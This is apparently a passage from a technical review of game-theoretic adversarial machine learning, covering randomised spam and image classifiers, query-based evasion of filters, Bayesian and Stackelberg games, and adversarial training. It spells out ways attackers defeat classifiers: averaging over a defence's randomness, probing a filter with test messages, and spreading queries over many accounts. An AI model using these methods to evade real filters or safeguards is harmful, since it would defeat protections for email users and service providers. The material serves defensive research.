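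But a simpler classifier that labels everything −1 does better, because its error is ½ whatever the attacker does. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with two classes, there is always a fixed classifier that does at least as well as a given mixture. That classifier may be outside the set from which the mixture draws, since a mixture can beat every classifier in its set.

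To see why, let *p(x)* be the probability that the random classifier labels input *x* as spam. Each cut-off *c* between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that labels *x* as spam whenever *p(x)* is greater than *c*. Suppose the attacker can alter a spam email until *p* falls to 0.3. The random classifier then misses it 70% of the time, and 70% of the fixed classifiers miss it. The same holds for every other input, so the random classifier's error equals the average error of the fixed ones, and at least one fixed classifier must do as well as the random one. In Meunier and colleagues' example, cut-offs below ½ give an error of 1 and the others give an error of ½, which averages to ¾.

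For a mixture, this fixed classifier is a weighted vote with an adjusted threshold. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the set of classifiers that contains it, both for mixtures and for classifiers that add random noise to their input or parameters. If the mixture's members are linear filters, the vote usually isn't linear, so the defender must be willing to use a more complicated rule.

This result is consistent with the spam example, which also has two classes, because disguise has a cost in that example. If spammers could lower any score by up to 2 units for free, drawing the threshold evenly from 8 to 10 would give an error of 17.5%, the average for the fixed thresholds in that range. A fixed threshold of 8 would still give an error of 10%. A random threshold deters spammers only if the risk of failure makes a disguise not worth its cost, and a free disguise is always worth trying.

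With more than two classes, randomising can help even when the attacker can alter images without penalty. Suppose three kinds of image, A, B and C, are equally common, and that any two kinds can be altered to look the same, but not all three at once. A fixed classifier must give one label to each of the three ambiguous images. It can protect A by labelling both of the ambiguous images that A can become as A, but then images of B and C can all be altered to fool it, and the error is ⅔. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability has an error of ½.

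Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to analyse such cases for discrete data and conclude that randomising can be crucial. In tests on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the benefit has been small when all the networks train against attacks on the mixture. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks this way, and accuracy under attack was just over one percentage point higher than for a single network. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took about twelve times as long.

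### Attacks that average over the randomness

Early random defences looked strong because the attackers in the tests didn't plan for the randomness. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each image by a random amount and adding a random border before classifying it, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The strongest attack in the paper used a small fixed set of these combinations and reduced one network's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. The paper dismissed an attack using a larger set as "computationally impossible".

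*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports such an attack. The attacker got past the defence by optimising the altered image to work on average across the random changes. The attackers in the games above already know the odds and choose the best response to them, so this result is not an argument against randomising in those games. But a test of a randomised defence must use an attacker who averages in this way.

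An attacker who averages the scores of the classifiers in a mixture can miss a successful attack. In Meunier and colleagues' example, the two classifiers compute the scores −x − ½ and x − ½. Their average is −½ everywhere, so an attack that follows the slope of the average has no direction to move in, although a step either way would fool one of the classifiers. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack inconsistent if it can miss a change that would succeed, and warns that such attacks make a mixture look more robust than it is.

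According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, researchers had shown by 2023 that mixtures built by existing methods were more vulnerable than first claimed. The 55% that Pinot and colleagues reported may also be too high, because their attack relied on averaging over the two networks. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) sets out two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, shows that existing attacks lack at least one of them, and proposes a new attack with guarantees for two-class linear classifiers.

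Weak tests can also make fixed defences look stronger than they are. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) studied attackers who repeatedly query a network and use its confidence scores to improve an altered image. One defence distorts these scores without changing the predicted label, so that the attacker searches in the wrong direction. When the attacker reversed direction each time the search got stuck, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Fu and colleagues' own defence, which is also non-random, makes the distortion harder to undo. They report that it beats a defence that adds random noise to the input, and the noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. But their method gives no protection against attackers who see only the label.

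### Attackers who try again

Repeated attempts are a more serious objection to randomising than averaging is. In the spam example, each email gets one chance. But if the defender draws a new threshold for every copy, a spammer can disguise an email once, send it several times, and profit if any copy gets through.

Suppose extra copies are free, a second delivery is worth nothing, and each spam email counts once in the error. With a threshold drawn uniformly from 8 to 10, sending two copies raises the error from 5% to 9.7%. Spammers lower the score of any spam below 10.5 to 9, and at least one copy gets through three times out of four. With three copies the error is 12.8%, which is worse than with the fixed threshold of 8. As the number of copies grows without limit, the error approaches 30%, because spammers need only lower the score to slightly below 10 and keep sending copies until one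 gets through, while the filter still blocks 5% of mail by mistake.

A defender who expects *n* copies can choose stricter odds. To deter all attacks, it must make the chance that at least one copy gets through no higher than the chance for a single email under the original odds. The error is then

10% × n/(n + 1),

which is 5% for one copy, 6.7% for two and 9.1% for ten. Randomising still beats the fixed threshold, but the advantage disappears as the number of copies grows.

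The defender can also make retrying harder by using the same draw for all copies of an email. If the draw depends only on the exact text, spammers can get a new one by changing a harmless character, so the defender would have to recognise similar emails or use one draw per sender. But if a draw lasts too long, a spammer can find the current threshold with test messages and then treat it as fixed. Spammers must also have no influence on the draw.

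### Identical emails, different verdicts

Under a random threshold, the filter may deliver one legitimate email and block another with the same text. That is hard to explain to the sender, and it would be harder to defend in a decision about a loan or a medical test. In the spam example, however, legitimate senders would be worse off under the best fixed threshold, which is 8. A threshold drawn uniformly from 8 to 10 never blocks an email more often than that, and it blocks almost all emails that score in that range less often. The objection is stronger if the alternative is a fixed threshold of 10, which would block no legitimate mail.

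One response is to remove the randomness after training. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to do this for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. The defender fixes a set of random draws in advance and classifies every input by majority vote across them. Identical inputs then always get the same label, and the classifier keeps its performance under attack.

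This doesn't work for the random threshold. A majority vote preserves a correct label only if the random classifier gives it more than half the time, whereas the random threshold deters spammers by making disguises fail *some* of the time. If the threshold is drawn evenly from 8 to 10, the majority vote is the same as a fixed threshold of about 9, which has an error of 17.5%.

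## How much depends on what each side knows about the other?

The simultaneous-move game assumes that each side knows the other's costs but not its move. In spam filtering, though, a spammer can often find out how a filter behaves by sending test messages, while the provider can only guess what a delivered spam email is worth to the spammer.

### When the conditions for playing Nash fail

Brückner and colleagues set four conditions for playing a Nash equilibrium: both sides move simultaneously, each has full knowledge of both sides' costs and options, both play rationally, and the game has only one equilibrium. They add that whether the first three hold depends strongly on the application.

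In the game with one spam email, the Nash weight of 0.704 is no longer the defender's best choice if the spammer can see the filter. If the spammer's cost of rewriting is half what the defender believes, the spammer moves the feature to 0.296 instead of 0.648, and the defender's cost rises from 0.272 to 0.437.

An irrational attacker can do more damage. A spammer who moved the feature to −5 would raise the defender's cost to 10.3 and their own from 0.58 to 32.5. Nobody minimising their own costs would do this, but Brückner and Scheffer note that a spammer may instead follow rules of thumb based on past experience and experiments with the filter. The fourth condition failed in the game with one legitimate email, where both players incurred high costs because they aimed at different equilibria.

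Brückner and Scheffer warn that the Nash filter is not guaranteed to be optimal if the attacker is irrational, can probe the filter or has several equilibria to choose from. In those cases, a defender may be "ill-advised to play the Nash equilibrium".

If the defender moves first, the attacker no longer has to know the defender's costs, because it can see the filter and respond to it. But this model assumes that the attacker knows the filter completely. Brückner and colleagues say this assumption is usually pessimistic, since neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full documentation of their security measures. Most real attackers have only partial knowledge of the filter.

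### Learning a filter from test messages

Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn what it doesn't know about the classifier. Their attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. It can submit any other email and see whether the filter blocks it, but it can't see the score.

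The attacker also measures how far each possible email is from the message it would like to send. It wants an email that the filter accepts and that is at most *k* times as far from that message as the closest accepted email. Lowd and Meek regard a type of filter as learnable in this sense if the number of test messages needed to find such an email grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding one such email is easier than reconstructing the whole filter.

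Linear filters turn out to be easy to beat. Suppose changing feature *j* by one unit costs *c_j* and lowers the score by *w_j*. If the score has to fall by *G*, using this feature alone costs

G · c_j / w_j.

If two features have weights of 3 and 1, and changing them costs 2 and 1 per unit, an attacker who must lower the score by 6 has a total cost of 4 when changing only the first feature and 6 when changing only the second. The cost of changing a combination of features is a weighted average of the single-feature totals, so it can't be lower than the cost of changing the best single feature.

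The attacker can find the best feature to change by varying one feature at a time until the verdict flips, then repeatedly halving the interval to pin down where it flips. Lowd and Meek prove that with continuous features and linear costs, an attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as it likes with a manageable number of queries. They also give algorithms for yes-or-no features and demonstrate them on real spam data.

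Under Brückner and Scheffer's squared-distance cost, changing a single feature is no longer the attacker's best option, because many small changes can add up to a smaller squared distance than one large change. The attacker then has to know the relative sizes of all the weights. The attacker can find these with the same searches, since the distance to the boundary along a feature is inversely proportional to that feature's weight.

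If the filter uses a single threshold and a spammer knows only that it lies between 0 and 14, the spammer can locate it to within 0.01 with eleven test messages. If the provider instead drew a new threshold for each email, test messages would reveal only the probabilities it uses to draw them.

Providers can limit how many messages each account may send. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider such limits largely sufficient against attacks that rely on queries, but attackers can open more accounts. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, cites a case from February 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic attributed to three competitors about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The competitors' aim was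 to copy the model's abilities, but someone trying to evade a filter could spread test messages over many accounts in the same way.

### What disclosure costs

An attacker who cannot send test messages may still benefit from knowing what kind of classifier the defender uses. Fenaux and colleagues studied this with image classifiers. Their attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, alters an image until the substitute mislabels it, and then submits the image to the real classifier, hoping that it mislabels the image too.

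In Fenaux and colleagues' game, the defender deploys either an ordinary model or a defended one, which has been made robust to altered images. The attacker chooses between the same two kinds of model as a substitute. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the deployed model gets wrong, and the defender's is the percentage it gets right, so the game is effectively zero-sum. To measure the payoffs, the researchers tested nine attacks using 181 models, some trained on CIFAR-10 and others on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes.

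Attackers usually did better when their substitute matched the defender's choice. The table shows the errors caused by one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet.

| | Defender uses an ordinary model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses an ordinary substitute** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Attacker uses a defended substitute** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a defended model and says so, the attacker picks a defended substitute and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by using an ordinary model 21.53% of the time. The average error rate is then 36.07%, whether the attacker's substitute is defended or ordinary. Fenaux and colleagues use the difference of 0.34 percentage points to measure how much disclosure hurts the defender.

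They repeated the calculation for each of the nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss from disclosure was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Disclosure could not have helped the defender in this comparison. In a zero-sum game, the Nash equilibrium gives the defender the lowest error it can guarantee with any mixture of its options. In Fenaux and colleagues' game, the defender who moves first has to choose a single option. That is the same as a mixture that gives one option a probability of 100%, so it can't guarantee a lower error than the equilibrium does. A fixed commitment does help the defender in the one-email game, which is not zero-sum.

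The extra errors also come entirely from revealing which model is in use. A defender who announced that it used an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, but kept each draw secret, would still have an error rate of 36.07%. So these results support keeping the draw secret, but not hiding the policy.

The differences are small partly because the attacker in the secret version already reasons correctly about the defender. An attacker who wrongly expects an ordinary model is much less effective. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, defended models had an error rate of 15.68% when the attacker used an ordinary substitute model and 29.47% when it used a defended one. Telling such an attacker about the defence would therefore raise the error rate by almost 14 percentage points, although in equilibrium disclosure does the defender no harm in this case. The value of secrecy depends on what the attacker would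 otherwise have guessed.

### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Many classifiers can also abstain, for example by sending a transaction to a human reviewer. Gaikwad studies a defender that can abstain on only a limited share of inputs, and finds that the inputs it should choose depend on whether the attacker already knows the classifier.

His example is a fraud filter that accepts transactions with a risk score below some threshold and may abstain on 30% of them. It could choose these at random or choose the 30% closest to the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold wants to get a transaction accepted with a score just below it. Abstaining near the threshold stops all such attempts, while random abstention lets 70% of them through and the attacker can try again after a failure.

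The spam filter with a single threshold shows why this can be useful. Suppose the provider accepts emails that score up to 8, blocks those above 10, and has people review the rest. If the reviewers always recognise spam, spammers must lower their scores to 8 to get through, which isn't worth it to them. The filter makes no errors, but 10% of all mail needs a review. With a fixed threshold of 8 and no reviewers, the provider would block that 10%.

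An attacker who does *not* know the boundary can benefit from the same rule, because each abstention reveals that the boundary is close. Random abstentions give no information about where it is. Gaikwad proves that, in the worst case, an attacker who wants a copy of the classifier with an error rate of ε needs about 1/ε times as many queries under random abstention. For an error rate of 1%, that is roughly 100 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

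The disadvantage of abstaining near the boundary is often smaller than this. In the fraud example it disappears, because accept and reject verdicts alone let the attacker find the threshold by repeated halving. It also disappears, up to constant factors, for linear classifiers if the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a normal distribution. Linear spam filters may therefore lose little by abstaining near the boundary. The worst-case result also assumes that the abstention band is no wider than the precision the attacker wants. A wider band reveals less about the exact boundary and stops more attempts by attackers who know the boundary.

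Gaikwad's tests support the theory only indirectly, because he did not test how quickly an attacker learns from abstentions. On seven classification tasks, he compared attackers who saw only labels with attackers who also received the nearest input of the opposite class, which reveals more than an abstention does. On census income data, a copy of the classifier built from 200 random queries disagreed with the original on 9.5% of cases when the attacker saw only labels, and on 1.8% with the extra information.

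In another test, an attacker who knew the boundary always succeeded against random abstention and never against abstention near the boundary. But the comparison was uneven, because the random rule abstained 30% of the time, while the band around the boundary covered about 90% of the available inputs. This band also covered every input the attacker was allowed to try, so the attacker could not have succeeded against it.

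A defender can mix the two rules, but changing the mixture never improves protection against both kinds of attacker at once. Gaikwad leaves open whether a rule that changes in response to past queries could do better.

### When the defender is unsure of the attacker's costs

The defender's ignorance is harder to remedy, because a defender can't send test messages to a spammer. Brückner and colleagues had failed to estimate even the one parameter that describes how much of a burden rewriting is. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade, Brückner and Scheffer, 2013) therefore models the defender as uncertain about the attacker's goal.

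Their model is a Bayesian game, in which a player may have private information, called its type. *Regression* means that the defender predicts a number instead of a class. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, restate the game as follows. The data generator wants the prediction for example *i* to be close to some target *z_i*, and minimises

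sum of b_i · (w·x_i′ − z_i)² + the squared distance between the old and new data.

The weights *b_i* measure how much the data generator cares about each example. The data generator knows them, but the defender has only a prior, a probability distribution over their possible values. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the data generator has a best response for every possible set of weights, and the defender chooses the classifier that minimises its average loss over the prior. If the prior puts all its probability on one set of weights, the Bayesian equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

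The one-email game shows what uncertainty does to the defender's choice. Suppose half of all spammers cannot change the feature at all, while the other half find it half as costly to change as before. Their average response to any weight is the same as in the original game, but individual emails now vary. If *m* is the average of the new feature and *V* is its variance, the defender's average loss is

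½(w·m − 1)² + ½V·w².

The second term has the same form as the penalty on large weights, so uncertainty about the attacker acts like a stronger penalty. This is because a large weight magnifies email differences that the defender can't predict. In the Bayesian equilibrium, *V* is 0.10 and the weight is 0.639. A defender who planned for the average spammer would choose 0.704, and one who ignored spammers would choose 0.667.

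The benefit in this example is tiny. Against the same emails, the average cost is 0.283 with the weight of 0.639 and 0.285 with the weight of 0.704. A defender would gain more if spammers differed more widely.

Großhans and colleagues give conditions under which the Bayesian equilibrium is unique. According to Guo and colleagues, these conditions cover only squared losses, and the method for computing the equilibrium is not guaranteed to converge. Guo and colleagues extend the existence and uniqueness results to a class of games with smooth, convex costs, which can include the logistic loss used in spam filtering.

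Their approach resembles the uniqueness proof for the simultaneous-move game. If the attacker has one of five possible cost functions, one can treat the attacker as five players, each with its own costs, and the defender plays against a weighted average of them. A continuous range of cost functions gives infinitely many players, which makes the problem infinite-dimensional. Guo and colleagues give algorithms with convergence guarantees for priors with finitely many values and for attackers with squared losses.

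Roussillon and Loiseau's defender likewise knows the possible types of attacker but not which one it faces. A defender may also be unsure which response the attacker will choose when several are equally good for the attacker. In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield and colleagues (2025) make the cautious assumption that the attacker will choose the response that is worst for the defender, as they did in their earlier work on a spam filter. Their method still requires an objective for the attacker.

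A Bayesian game weakens the assumption of shared knowledge but doesn't remove it. When both sides move at once, the attacker has to predict the defender's weights. These depend on the prior, so the attacker needs to know what the defender believes. As Guo and colleagues note, John Harsanyi's proof that finite Bayesian games have equilibria assumes that all players share a prior and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) studies players who do not know how likely each type is, which relaxes a related assumption. Spammers and email providers seem unlikely to agree even roughly on these probabilities.

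### Forecasting the attacker instead

David Ríos Insua, Roi Naveiro and their co-authors drop the assumption of shared knowledge. In their approach, adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible choices and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

In the intrusion game, the defender should monitor whenever it puts the probability of an attack above 10%. It doesn't need an equilibrium to see this, but it does need the probability, which it can estimate by simulating the attacker's decision:

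1. Draw a value for a successful attack from a plausible range, for example from 1 to 5.
2. Draw a guess at how likely the attacker thinks monitoring is, for example anywhere from 0% to 100%.
3. Work out whether an attacker with this prize and this belief would attack, if being caught costs 1.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the answer is yes.

With these ranges and every value equally likely, the attacker attacks in about 73% of the draws, so the defender monitors.

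For a spam filter, the same idea generalises the correction that Dalvi and colleagues made in 2004. The probability of seeing message *x′* among spam becomes

sum of P(x | spam) · P(a spammer turns x into x′) over all original messages x.

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the second factor is always 0 or 1, because the defender knows exactly how the attacker will rewrite each message. Here it can take any value between 0 and 1, which allows for attackers whose costs are unknown or who make mistakes.

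### The game theorists' reply

A game theorist can object that step 2 leaves the problem unsolved. The simulated attacker is unsure whether the defender will monitor, but a real attacker who could repeat the calculation would know that the defender always monitors and would stay away. The forecast of 73% would then be far too high, and monitoring would be a waste. The defender can add another round of reasoning, in which the attacker anticipates this, but the answer may change with each round, and the defender has to stop somewhere. At an equilibrium, further rounds would not change the answer.

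Relying on a forecast is also risky. The table shows the defender's average payoff in the intrusion game for three strategies.

| Defender's strategy | Attacks 2% of the time | Attacks 10% of the time | Always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never monitor** | −0.14 | −0.70 | −7.00 |
| **Always monitor** | −0.94 | −0.70 | +2.00 |
| **Monitor three days in four (Nash)** | −0.74 | −0.70 | −0.25 |

A defender who expects an attack 2% of the time will never monitor, and does much better than the Nash defender if that expectation is right. But an attacker who discovers this will always attack. The Nash defender never loses more than 0.75 on average. In the one-email game, however, the Nash defender's loss has no upper limit if the attacker behaves strangely.

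Supporters of forecasting can answer that the Nash strategy also relies on a forecast. Monitoring three days in four deters attacks only because a successful one is worth 3 to the attacker. If it were worth 9, the attacker would gain an average of 1.5 per attempt, and the defender would do better to monitor every day.

The dispute matters less when the attacker can see the defender's choice. In the threshold example, suppose the provider doesn't know how much spammers gain from a delivered email. Lowering the threshold by one unit blocks another 5% of all mail by mistake. It also stops disguised spam amounting to 12.5% of all mail, but only if delivery is worth more to spammers than the cost of lowering spam from 10 to the current threshold. The provider should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the probability that delivery is worth more than this cost falls to 40%.

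If every value from 0 to 4 is equally likely, the best threshold is 7.6, with an expected error of 16%. Adversarial risk analysis and a Bayesian game in which the defender moves first both give this answer, because spammers respond to the actual threshold, not a guess about it. The two approaches can disagree only when the attacker also has to guess.

Data on how attackers respond to incentives could help decide between the equilibrium and simulation predictions. In the equilibrium of the intrusion game, a bigger prize leads to more monitoring but leaves the frequency of attacks unchanged. In the simulation, doubling the range of prizes raises the forecast from 73% to 84%. If the price of stolen card details rose, banks' own costs stayed the same, and attempted fraud remained higher after banks had time to adjust their checks, that would count against the equilibrium prediction.

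A provider could also check its forecasts directly by writing down how likely it thinks each kind of disguise is before it changes its filter, then comparing these probabilities with the spam that arrives. If they proved accurate over several changes of filter, it could reasonably rely on them, but an equilibrium strategy would be safer if spammers kept switching to disguises it had rated unlikely. The most useful test would add adversarial risk analysis to the four strategies that Großhans and colleagues compared (Bayesian, Nash, minimax and ordinary linear regression) and run all five against attackers who can react to the filter they face.

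## What do these games say about building robust classifiers today?

Adversarial training is the standard defence for neural networks that recognise images. It is a zero-sum game in which the defender commits to a network and the attacker then alters each image. In Brückner and Scheffer's terms, it is the worst-case version of the Stackelberg game.

### Adversarial training as a game

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the game its usual form. The defender chooses the network's parameters θ to

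minimise the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where *x* is an image, *y* its label, *L* the loss and *S* the set of changes the attacker may make. Usually *S* limits how far each pixel can move, for example by 8/255 of its range. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's best response to the network. Training approximates the solution as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and start from a random allowed change to each.
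2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and bring back any pixel that has moved too far. Repeat this several times.
3. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Continue with the next batch.

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although the attacker will react to the new parameters. In Brückner and Scheffer's game this would be a mistake, because the slope of the defender's objective has an extra term for the attacker's reaction. That term vanishes in a zero-sum game because the attacker has already raised the loss as far as it can, so a slight change in its response barely affects the loss. Danskin's theorem makes this precise. Neural networks don't meet its exact conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

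On CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked ones.

Like these games, adversarial training has the defender anticipate the attacker's response. But it replaces the transformation cost with a fixed limit, so the attacker can make any change within that limit without penalty and none beyond it. It also assumes that the attacker tries to cause every kind of error, rather than only those that serve the attacker's aims.

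Assuming that an attacker can alter legitimate mail as well as spam can lead to a bad spam filter. Suppose the provider in the threshold example considers a blocked legitimate email three times as harmful as a missed spam, and spammers can lower their scores by up to 2 points. If only spam moves, the best fixed threshold is 10, which stops half the spam and blocks no legitimate mail. If the provider assumes the attacker can also raise the scores of legitimate mail by 2 points, it will choose a threshold of 12, and real spammers would get all their spam through.

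### When training goes round in circles

Adversarial training can fail even when the zero-sum game has a good solution. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this for a linear support vector machine in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Each feature has an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the features are independent once the label is known. The attacker can move every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

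Balcan and colleagues study full best responses, in which the attacker makes the most damaging change to the data, the defender refits completely to the changed data, and the attacker responds to the new classifier. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. If the defender gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers its average to −0.01. The refitted classifier then gives it a negative weight, so the attacker raises the average to 0.03 instead, and the next refit makes the weight positive again. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter went through a similar cycle with the words that spammers added and dropped.

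According to the theorem, the weights never settle if there are enough non-robust features, each with an average below half the attacker's limit, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, and the defender's weights are the same in every equilibrium. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature only until its average is zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful signal, so the defender gives it no weight. The attacker could shift it further but has no reason to, because changing a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the classifier's output.

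The defender can find this solution by working out the worst attack on *each candidate* classifier instead of the worst attack on the previous one. For a linear classifier the formula is simple. The loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + ε · sum of |w_j|),

and ordinary minimisation finds the best weights.

In a test on artificial data, one feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features each had an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker could move each feature by 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. The direct method scored 70% in both cases, the most that the one robust feature allows.

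Ordinary adversarial training takes small steps, and another experiment suggests that the size of the steps matters. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. When the defender took one gradient step between attacks, alternating training did about as well as the direct method. A second step reduced its accuracy under attack by 10 points, and a third by almost 20. The failure seems to come from fitting the last attack too closely. The theorem also assumes a linear classifier and exact best responses, so it doesn't show that adversarial training of neural networks must fail.

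### An attacker with the wrong goal

Another flaw comes from the loss that the attacker maximises. Training cannot easily minimise the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps, so it minimises a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The defender can safely minimise such a loss because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error. But an attacker who maximises it only raises that upper bound, which does not necessarily cause an error.

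*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example. In the ten-class version, one change to an image gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the network still picks the correct label. Another change gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The cross-entropy is only 0.71, but the network picks the wrong label. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change and fails.

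This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss is then highest where the correct label is least probable. So the flaw doesn't affect a spam filter that only accepts or blocks.

Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy as the defender's loss but give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises that label's score furthest above the correct label's score. It then uses the change that produces the largest gap, and the defender trains to lower the cross-entropy on the resulting image. If the attacker finds the true maximum, it finds an error whenever an allowed change can cause one. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, one for each wrong label.

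The new method prevented robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training. With standard adversarial training, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end. With the new method and ten attack steps, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. But a defender who saves the best version of the network gains much less from the new method. Against a stronger attack, the best versions scored 44.4% with standard training and 44.3% with the new method, though the new method was 1.7 points more accurate on clean images.

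The new objective also provides a simple and effective test of robustness. On nine leading networks, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that runs longer and restarts several times.

Robey and colleagues call the game non-zero-sum for a narrower reason than Brückner and Scheffer do. Their attacker still wants to cause the same classification errors that the defender wants to avoid. The two sides need different smooth objectives only because neither can optimise the error directly. The model still doesn't cover attackers with other goals, such as a spammer who wants to sell a product.

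### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that robustness can lower accuracy on clean data even with unlimited training data. In their example, one feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the attacker cannot usefully change it. Many other features are each slightly related to the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. The attacker can make that average predict the wrong label by shifting each of these features slightly.

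A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data is wrong on 1% of inputs. Even if all those errors fall among the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is misleading, the classifier gets at least four-fifths of those inputs right by following the weak features. The attacker can take an input whose strong feature is correct and reverse its weak ones. The result looks just like a clean input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier mislabels it at least four times out of five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

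In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's error on clean data is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

At 96% clean accuracy, this limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images don't resemble this example. If images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, the defender can assign each image to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than *r* leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier makes no errors with or without an attack.

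Yang and colleagues measured the distances between training images of different classes in four image collections. On CIFAR-10, the closest such images were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes a pixel by 0.031. The classes in the other collections were also well separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the accuracy that robust networks lose to current training methods. They found that these networks did much better on training images than on new ones, and that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed the gap for two of the methods.

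However, a defender may be unable to learn a good classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set, there are families of problems on which every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack. This holds even though a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack exists and a simple method reaches 100% accuracy on clean data. In the proof, the simple method reads the label from one feature. The attacker must be able to change that feature, since the resulting classifier would otherwise be robust.

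This weakens Yang and colleagues' conclusion that better training should be enough, though it doesn't show that image recognition belongs to such a family. Separation is also less plausible for spam. In the threshold example, legitimate scores end exactly where spam scores begin, so any attack on the score forces the defender to accept some errors. If all spam scored at least 12, the defender could set a threshold of 10 and make no errors even after spammers adapted.

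Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but that it reduced accuracy with more data. The advantage of Brückner and colleagues' spam filters similarly shrank on larger training sets.

### What robustness costs in practice

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of its models, published up to 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The table shows averages for three of the four test settings. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by up to 4/255 on ImageNet. The last two columns give the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

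| Dataset | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss against a similar network | Loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| **CIFAR-100** | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| **ImageNet** | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

How much clean accuracy robust classifiers lose depends heavily on which models are compared. Fenaux and colleagues found average clean accuracies on ImageNet of 75.8% for 68 ordinary models and 71.7% for 17 robust ones, a difference of about 4 points. Bunzel's comparison with the best ordinary network gives a difference of almost 18 points. Comparing networks of the same design is the fairest way to isolate the effect of robust training, but a company choosing a classifier could also pick a better design, so the larger difference matters too.

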